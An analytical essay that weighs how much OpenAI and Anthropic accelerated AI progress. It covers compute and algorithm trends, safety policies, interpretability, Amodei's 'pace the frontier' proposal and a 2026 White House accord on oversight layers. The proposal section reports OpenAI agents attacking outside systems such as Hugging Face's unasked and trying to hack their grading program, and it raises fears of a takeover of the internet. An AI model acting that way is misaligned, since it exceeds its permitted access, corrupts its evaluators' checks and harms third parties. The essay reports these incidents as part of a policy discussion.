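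In 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, people worried about AI risk argued on online forums about how much OpenAI had sped up AI progress. Some of their estimates cover the whole AI safety movement, which they think also helped DeepMind and Anthropic get started. The table also includes Ben Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 and the view of François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, that OpenAI slowed progress.

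| Estimated effect | What it refers to | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months earlier (90% range 1 to 18 months) | The scaling laws or a model like GPT-3 | Cottier |
| 3 to 7 years earlier | A chatbot like ChatGPT | Forum commenter |
| 6 months to 3 years earlier | AI progress, through safety-minded staff at OpenAI | Forum commenter |
| About 5 years earlier | AI progress, through the whole safety movement | Forum commenter |
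| More than 10 years earlier (3% chance) | AGI, through the whole safety movement | Forum commenter |
| 5 to 10 years later | AGI | Chollet |

All of these are judgements, not measurements. Cottier at least based his on interviews and a study of the models that followed GPT-3.

The commenter who guessed a speedup of three to seven years argued that few organisations could have made OpenAI's bet on scaling, and even fewer would have. Others thought labs that openly aimed at AGI had made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training a general model, when most companies would have considered the idea science fiction.

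People with lower estimates reply that somebody would have tried the experiment once chips became cheap enough. The video game industry and others were already paying for better chips, and each improvement let more groups afford it. One commenter thought that even a ten-year head start would have brought AGI forward by less than four years. Many people also think the pace of progress depends mostly on hardware and research outside OpenAI, so no single lab could change it much.

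Chollet said in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, according to Benzinga's *Google Engineer Says Sam Altman-Led OpenAI Set Back AI Research Progress*. He blamed OpenAI for ending open publication of frontier research and for drawing attention away from everything except language models. Google's restrictions on its papers support the first complaint. But language models have improved so much since then that a delay of five years or more is hard to believe. Six months later, Chollet himself called the result of OpenAI's o3 model on his reasoning test an important advance.

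### What Google and Anthropic already had

Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, and followed it with LaMDA in 2021. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on both, left that year after Google declined to release a chatbot to the public. They founded Character.AI and released a public chatbot in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

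So a public chatbot would have come without OpenAI, but it's less clear that it would have set off the same rush. ChatGPT was a much more obvious threat to Google's search business than Character.AI, because people could ask it for help with work, while Character.AI's users mostly talked to invented characters.

Anthropic had also trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before selling it. Dario Amodei had given the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about a later model. But Anthropic's founders had learned to build such models at OpenAI, so the unreleased Claude is weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had never existed.

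Google's record is the better guide, and it suggests that the gap existed partly because Google was unwilling to release its chatbot when no competitor had forced it to. A startup such as Character.AI would probably have forced it to within a year or two by showing how many people wanted to use a chatbot. The guess of three to seven years for ChatGPT therefore looks too high, unless OpenAI's earlier papers were a large part of why Google had scaled up its models.

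### Did money and compute change course?

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, private investment in generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, according to Stanford's *AI Index* for 2024. Private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly, so at first investors mostly moved money from other kinds of AI.

The larger increase came later, when the biggest cloud companies quadrupled their capital spending. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling each year and Anthropic's quadrupling. ChatGPT surely helped start this boom, though any chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would have attracted a lot of money.

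The labs could grow this fast partly because other organisations had most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's AI compute in total. A successful lab can therefore speed up frontier research by outbidding other users for chips. Once the leading labs use most of the chips, they can grow only about as fast as chip production, and another competitor will have less effect on the pace of research.

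The compute used in the largest training runs is a more direct test. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. In late 2015, models began to appear that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time. OpenAI had only just opened, so it wasn't responsible for this jump. Companies such as Google built these models, which included DeepMind's AlphaGo.

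Training compute didn't make an obvious jump after ChatGPT either. Epoch AI later found that it grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024, and *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* uses Epoch's figure of about fourfold for top models. Compute for large models in 2023 and early 2024 was roughly in line with the earlier trend.

This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI did not make training runs grow faster than before, but the company could still have prevented a slowdown. When a run cost a few thousand dollars, a lab could multiply its budget by four without asking anyone. By 2020 the same increase took millions of dollars, and by 2023 tens or hundreds of millions, which required investors or executives who believed in scaling. We can't tell from the steady trend alone whether growth would have slowed without GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

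### What if algorithms matter more?

OpenAI's most famous contribution was persuading others to spend more on compute. If most AI progress comes from something other than compute, that contribution explains less of the progress that followed.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of its models' loss after pretraining. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also says that algorithmic progress was the main source of the recent growth in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

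Kaplan's figure is at most about 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. If training compute had grown fourfold every year since GPT-3, the largest runs of mid-2026 would have used around 1.3 × 10^27 operations, 13 times Kaplan's figure. His co-founder Sam McCandlish likewise credited better algorithms with much of the recent improvement, as 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reported. Kaplan and McCandlish were listed first and second on OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, so neither has a history of underrating compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

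Lower training costs help late starters and would make any one lab's head start less durable. The 100,000 H100 chips that xAI first installed in Memphis could perform 10^26 operations in about a month at a typical 40% of their peak speed. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN worried that lower training costs would make it much harder for governments to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters.

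Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, a lab that started two years late could match the first lab's original model with a hundredth of the compute, or with a quarter if the yearly fall were only twofold. This is the most favourable form of the inherited-compute argument, but it assumes that algorithms would have improved just as fast without the first lab.

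According to an earlier estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Much of the remaining gap came from improvements that help more as models get bigger.

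Most of the measured efficiency gain at large scale came from Google's transformer and DeepMind's 2022 correction to OpenAI's scaling rule, so on this evidence OpenAI did not develop the two most valuable algorithms of the period. The transformer's advantage over an older recurrent design grew with scale, from 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 operations to 26 times less at 3 × 10^16.

But those algorithms were so valuable only because labs trained very large models, which OpenAI had persuaded them to do. Large runs also expose mistakes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that DeepMind's correction took so long partly because the error made little difference until training runs became huge. A field that waited two years to scale up would have cheaper chips, but it would still have to learn some lessons by training big models.

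Better data may matter more than better designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for the same test scores by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Many groups collected and filtered those data, so much of this progress would probably have happened without OpenAI. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main value of better designs was to make large training runs possible.

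### OpenAI's effect on pace

Reasoning models are the best evidence that OpenAI changed the pace of AI progress, not just when it started. Kaplan's figures show how much reinforcement learning can add to a pretrained model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Radar Digital reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

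In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's models accounted for the acceleration at first, and Anthropic's scores didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. If Anthropic didn't need OpenAI's example to do this, then without OpenAI the frontier would have sped up about a year later. But Anthropic had both that example and DeepSeek's published method, so the delay might have been longer. Several other groups were already close to DeepSeek's method, though, so a delay of many years is unlikely.

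The pace of progress may have changed again in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code has been falling about seven times faster since February than in the previous four years. According to Radar Digital, measures of what the models can do haven't accelerated nearly as much. So far, this evidence is only about OpenAI's own training and doesn't show whether OpenAI has affected training at other labs.

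AI systems also help with AI research, so an early model can make its successors arrive sooner. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half once the growth in research compute is counted. He uses a model in which:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

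In this model, doubling research compute with the same labour makes software progress 37% faster. The investment boom after ChatGPT could therefore have improved algorithms as well as paying for larger training runs.

With these findings, the head-start formula gives a rough estimate of the speedup. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress, with spending on training compute and data making up the rest. If algorithms had improved just as fast without OpenAI and only the rest had been delayed, a two-year head start would bring AGI forward by 5 to 10 months. If half of the algorithmic progress had also been delayed, because researchers had fewer chips for experiments, the figure would be 14 to 17 months. A six-month head start would give figures a quarter as large.

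The calculation leaves out any lasting increase in pace from reasoning models or competition, so the true effect could be larger. A speedup of five or ten years would require either a very long head start or a large increase in pace that no other lab would have brought about, and the evidence supports neither.

### Did the early start give people time to prepare?

Some people think OpenAI's head start was useful even if it brought AGI closer. ChatGPT gave governments and the public an early warning, and safety researchers got real systems to study. In the example where a two-year head start shrinks to six months, language models exist for 18 months longer before AGI arrives.

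Those extra months with language models may be worth more than the six months lost. Before language models, many safety researchers worried about an AI that would follow instructions literally because it couldn't understand what people meant. Language models turned out to be fairly good at understanding what people mean, so some of the earlier work addressed problems that now seem less important. More years without language models might have produced more such work.

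OpenAI's staff also worried about a "hardware overhang". If nobody tried to build large models for years, chips would keep improving, and the first serious attempt could bring a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Sam Altman made this argument publicly in February 2023, saying an earlier start would probably mean a slower transition. But the argument holds only if the supply of chips would have grown about as fast without AI. Spending on AI since ChatGPT has paid for a great many chips, and by early 2024 Altman was looking for investors to expand chip production.

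The main objection is that language models may always precede AGI by roughly the same interval, because they are useful enough to attract the money that pays for the next stage. In that case, OpenAI brought both forward by the same amount. This gave nobody extra time with language models before AGI, and it left less time for a community of safety researchers that was growing anyway.

The strength of this defence therefore depends on how much the head start shrinks. If chips mostly determine when AGI arrives, early language models gave a warning without bringing AGI much closer. If new ideas determine it, and GPT-3 was a necessary step, OpenAI used up time that safety researchers needed. The importance of algorithms in Kaplan's account somewhat supports the second view, but many of those algorithms came from elsewhere and depended on compute, so the truth is probably in between. Nobody knows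 whether researchers and governments made good use of any time they gained.

### The Open Philanthropy grant

In 2017 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, mainly to get a seat on its board and a chance to influence how the lab handled AI risk. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, took the seat. People who share the grantmaker's concerns have argued since then about whether its money sped up the technology it was worried about.

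The $30 million grant was about as much as OpenAI spent in 2017, and nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million it says it raised in donations. One critic compared research at OpenAI to drawing balls from an urn, with each draw costing $1 million and having a 1% chance of an impressive result. On those assumptions, the chance of at least one such result would be 63% with $100 million and 73% with $130 million. If OpenAI needed such a result to attract Microsoft in 2019, the grant could have mattered.

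However, a former board member of another AI company said that investors had repeatedly funded that company based on its story and fairly small milestones. OpenAI had famous researchers and rich backers, so it would probably have found the money elsewhere or looked for investors sooner. That seems more plausible than a collapse, and suggests the money itself sped up OpenAI by a few months at most.

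The board seat is harder to value. One defender thought the grant would be an excellent trade if it made the AI race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on safety. Others thought the grant sped up the race much more, and one said even a 0.1% speedup might outweigh the benefit. They made up these percentages to illustrate the choice. In an interview in early 2023, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but said that OpenAI had also set useful precedents and that its overall effect was "highly debatable".

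Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors fired Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. Whatever influence Open Philanthropy had gained from its grant was not enough to control the company when the directors and chief executive disagreed.

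The grant may have had more effect through recruitment, if people worried about AI risk took it as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work. The table's estimate of six months to three years refers to the work of such people, though the commenter who made it thought most of them would have worked there without the grant.

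## What happens when a new lab is founded for safety?

Open Philanthropy tried to make AI safer by joining the board of an existing lab. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, tried to do so by starting a new lab in 2021. Anthropic probably got rival labs to publish safety policies somewhat sooner, and it clearly influenced AI safety research. But it also became one of the labs that set the pace of AI development, and the major labs have all loosened promises that might have put them behind their competitors.

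### The argument for building it

Dario Amodei restated Anthropic's reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He argued that many companies and governments can build powerful AI, so it matters a great deal how carefully they do it. A careful lab can invent better safety methods, show rivals that caution is practical, and campaign for good laws. Amodei recalled the hope that such a company could make AI less risky overall than if it didn't exist.

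The argument assumes that powerful AI is coming no matter who builds it. By 2021 this looked right, since DeepMind had already trained a model better than GPT-3 and Google was about to. But Anthropic's founders had helped make it right. *Core Views on AI Safety* says that several of them made the idea of scaling precise in 2019, while at OpenAI. Even if a lab can't change whether powerful AI arrives, it can make it arrive sooner. Every lab can also use the same argument. If five labs each go ahead because the other four would, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had all held back.

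Anthropic's founders also believed that safety researchers need frontier models, because the most serious problems may not appear in weaker ones. Amodei's own view of the early models makes this argument less convincing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If that comparison is right, Anthropic's early models can't have taught it much about the risks that worry Amodei most, though they did bring in the staff and money to study later models.

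Outsiders can study frontier models too, if a lab gives them access or releases its weights. Anthropic now works with outside evaluators who have nearly the same access as its employees. But they need the lab's permission, and they can rarely test a new training method on a frontier model. The case for owning such a model is therefore stronger than it was in 2021.

The third assumption is that a safety-minded lab can raise other labs' standards, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. The mechanism is plausible, but his account is our only evidence of how strong it is. Mowshowitz (2026) suspects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates mention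 a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate its appeal.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic draws other labs into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. The race to the top doesn't make up for this if the best safety standards are still too low. In the 2023 discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one sympathetic reader had raised a similar worry about speeding up the race. Amodei partly agrees, writing that a leading lab has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field. He adds that a lab can raise standards to some extent without leading, which weakens the case for Anthropic to lead.

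### Did rivals copy its safety policy?

The best test of the race to the top is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic published in September 2023 and calls the first policy of its kind. It matched each level of dangerous ability with the safeguards a lab should have ready. For example, a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would need much better protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

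OpenAI followed three months later and Google DeepMind eight months later.

| Lab | First policy | Main promise | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | To pause if safeguards weren't ready for the next level of danger | May 2025: narrowed its promise about preventing theft of models. February 2026: dropped the firm commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Not to release a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards, or develop one further if its risk was still "critical" | April 2025: stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category, and allowed itself to lower safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones |
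| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | To test regularly for "critical capability levels" and apply safeguards when models reached them | February 2025: added deceptive AI to its risks, but said its adoption of the measures might depend on other labs. September 2025: added harmful manipulation |

The order is consistent with Anthropic leading and its rivals following, but governments were also pushing labs in the same direction. Seven companies, including these three, had made voluntary safety promises at the White House in July 2023. Britain then asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit that November, and OpenAI announced a week before the summit that it was working on one. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised to write such policies. The idea of such policies also wasn't entirely Anthropic's,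 since the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop it and recommended it to other labs.

Anthropic and METR seem to have supplied much of the design, while governments set the deadlines. If Anthropic had not existed, OpenAI and Google would probably still have published something for the summits, but it might have been less specific about which abilities required which safeguards.

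GovAI describes these policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The European Commission had already proposed the EU act in 2021, so the policies presumably influenced later additions and guidance. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But each developer still decides most of what its framework contains, so it can weaken a promise by publishing a new version.

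### What happened to the promises

Anthropic narrowed its security promise eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it treated as needing stronger safeguards. The promise no longer covered some attacks by sophisticated insiders. This may have been a realistic correction, because defending against a determined employee is very hard, but the timing made it look as if Anthropic was adjusting the standard to fit the product.

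The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* went much further, separating what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors went ahead. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and to improve transparency and accountability, and the rewrite did add public risk reports and rules for outside review. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had gone through nine versions by July, five of them that year, and now has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

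In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". The employee pointed out that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed revisions and had stated that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a contract, but it also means the original promise to pause was weaker than most readers thought.

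By early 2026, the policies of all three labs allowed them to relax at least some safeguards if their competitors didn't have them. Other labs readily followed Anthropic's example when it involved testing models and writing reports, which put a relatively small burden on them. A promise to stop is a far greater burden, and Anthropic itself no longer makes one as firmly as it did in 2023.

### How much did Anthropic hold back?

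Anthropic's clearest act of restraint was holding back the first version of Claude in 2022. It gave up a chance to be first with a popular chatbot, which might have been worth billions of dollars. But the decision can't have delayed public chatbots by more than a few months, since Character.AI and OpenAI both released theirs before the end of that year. Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

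That month Anthropic also wrote in its *Core Views* that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. In April, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which the company planned a model ten times as capable as the best existing ones. The company also predicted in the document that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. It's hard to see how Anthropic could train the best models without advancing AI capabilities.

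According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. It then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Critics are right that Anthropic changed course, although it never published a formal promise to stay second. Its models led the Artificial Analysis index for most of the autumn of 2026, and it became a public company in November. Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, has so far kept its models private.

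Anthropic has been more willing to delay releases than development. In April 2026 it initially gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, so that they could fix security flaws before attackers found them. Limiting access protects the public, but the lab can still use the model to help build the next one.

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from Anthropic's own staff. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

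### Did it redirect safety research?

Anthropic's best-known research speciality is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In October 2023, Anthropic researchers showed that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, could separate these mixed responses in a simple language model.

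The autoencoder takes a list of the model's internal activity, x, and turns it into a much longer list of features, f. It then tries to rebuild the original list from the features, giving x̂. Training minimises:

(size of x − x̂)² + λ × (sum of the features' strengths)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the strength of the second penalty. The best solution therefore describes each moment of the model's activity with a few features out of thousands or millions. Researchers can look at the text that activates each feature and may find that it stands for something recognisable, such as a city or a type of programming error.

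Other labs took up the method quickly. In June 2024, a month after Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI published an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. Google DeepMind released hundreds of autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models that July. Neel Nanda, who led this work at DeepMind, had worked at Anthropic.

Anthropic's founding made less difference to interpretability research than this adoption suggests. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, had started this work at Google and continued it at OpenAI, and might well have kept doing it there if Anthropic had never existed. An independent team had also described a very similar use of sparse autoencoders a few weeks before Anthropic did. Anthropic's main contribution was probably to give the subject a large team and frontier models, which made it look like a serious career to other researchers.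 Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results. In 2025 DeepMind's team made them a lower priority after a simpler technique did better at detecting harmful requests.

Constitution-based training, which Anthropic published in December 2022, spread for more commercial reasons. In the first stage, a model writes an answer, criticises it against a written list of principles and revises it. The developers then train the model on the revised answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better follows the principles, and the developers use reinforcement learning to reward answers like the ones it chose. Human raters had previously made most of these comparisons, which was expensive.

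Google researchers reported in 2023 that feedback from AI worked about as well as human feedback for summarising text. DeepSeek cited Anthropic's constitutional AI method in its V3 report and used a version of it to judge answers that a program couldn't check. This is good evidence that a safety lab can change how its rivals train models. But DeepSeek used the method largely to make V3 more useful, so a method developed for safety also helped a competitor improve its product.

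### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Until 2026, Amodei mainly wanted laws that would make labs more transparent. In an essay that June, he wrote that such measures weren't enough, though they had felt like all that was possible. Mythos Preview's effect on cybersecurity had convinced him that AI was now a matter of national security.

In September Amodei went further and called for labs to slow down, or "pace the frontier", for two reasons. First, AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to, and had tried to hack into the program grading them. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

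His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuous access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other labs.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
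3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to study alignment. He was not proposing to halt training.

Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort. But Anthropic was not the only source of this concern. Amodei's essay linked to the letter's website, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses the letter. A few days before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also written that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's actions were less consistent. A New York legislator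 quoted by Axios said the company had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

In November Amodei announced two steps Anthropic was taking alone. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei argued that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The 14-day wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

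The six-week delay is a real sacrifice, but the waiting period is very short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow before AI became critically powerful. Six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Amodei proposes a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days. Six of those would total 12 to 18 months, much closer to the time Amodei wants to gain. The effective delay would be shorter still, because labs could keep using their older models for research while they waited.

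Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

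Other critics worry that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents. That depends on the rules. A waiting period that applied only to frontier models would give new labs time to catch up, but mandatory evaluators and audits would burden a small lab more than Google.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

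1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from accessing outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
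4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other layers and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord allows for turning these measures into law later, but creates no legal requirements now. Gan points out that it has no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, and doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI.

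The accord therefore took up the least demanding part of Amodei's plan. An outside auditor resembles his embedded evaluators, but the accord doesn't promise auditors the same access as employees. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei had published his essay less than three weeks earlier, and it may have helped put oversight on the agenda. The run of incidents in which models broke into outside systems was probably a stronger reason, since the accord addresses that behaviour directly.

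American antitrust law may prevent the labs from agreeing among themselves to slow development. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that such an agreement between competitors could appear to restrict output. Even a small risk of prosecution could discourage the labs, so Felstead recommends new legislation or guidance from regulators. Amodei likewise says that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Three weeks before the accord, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause, arguing that China would not stop.
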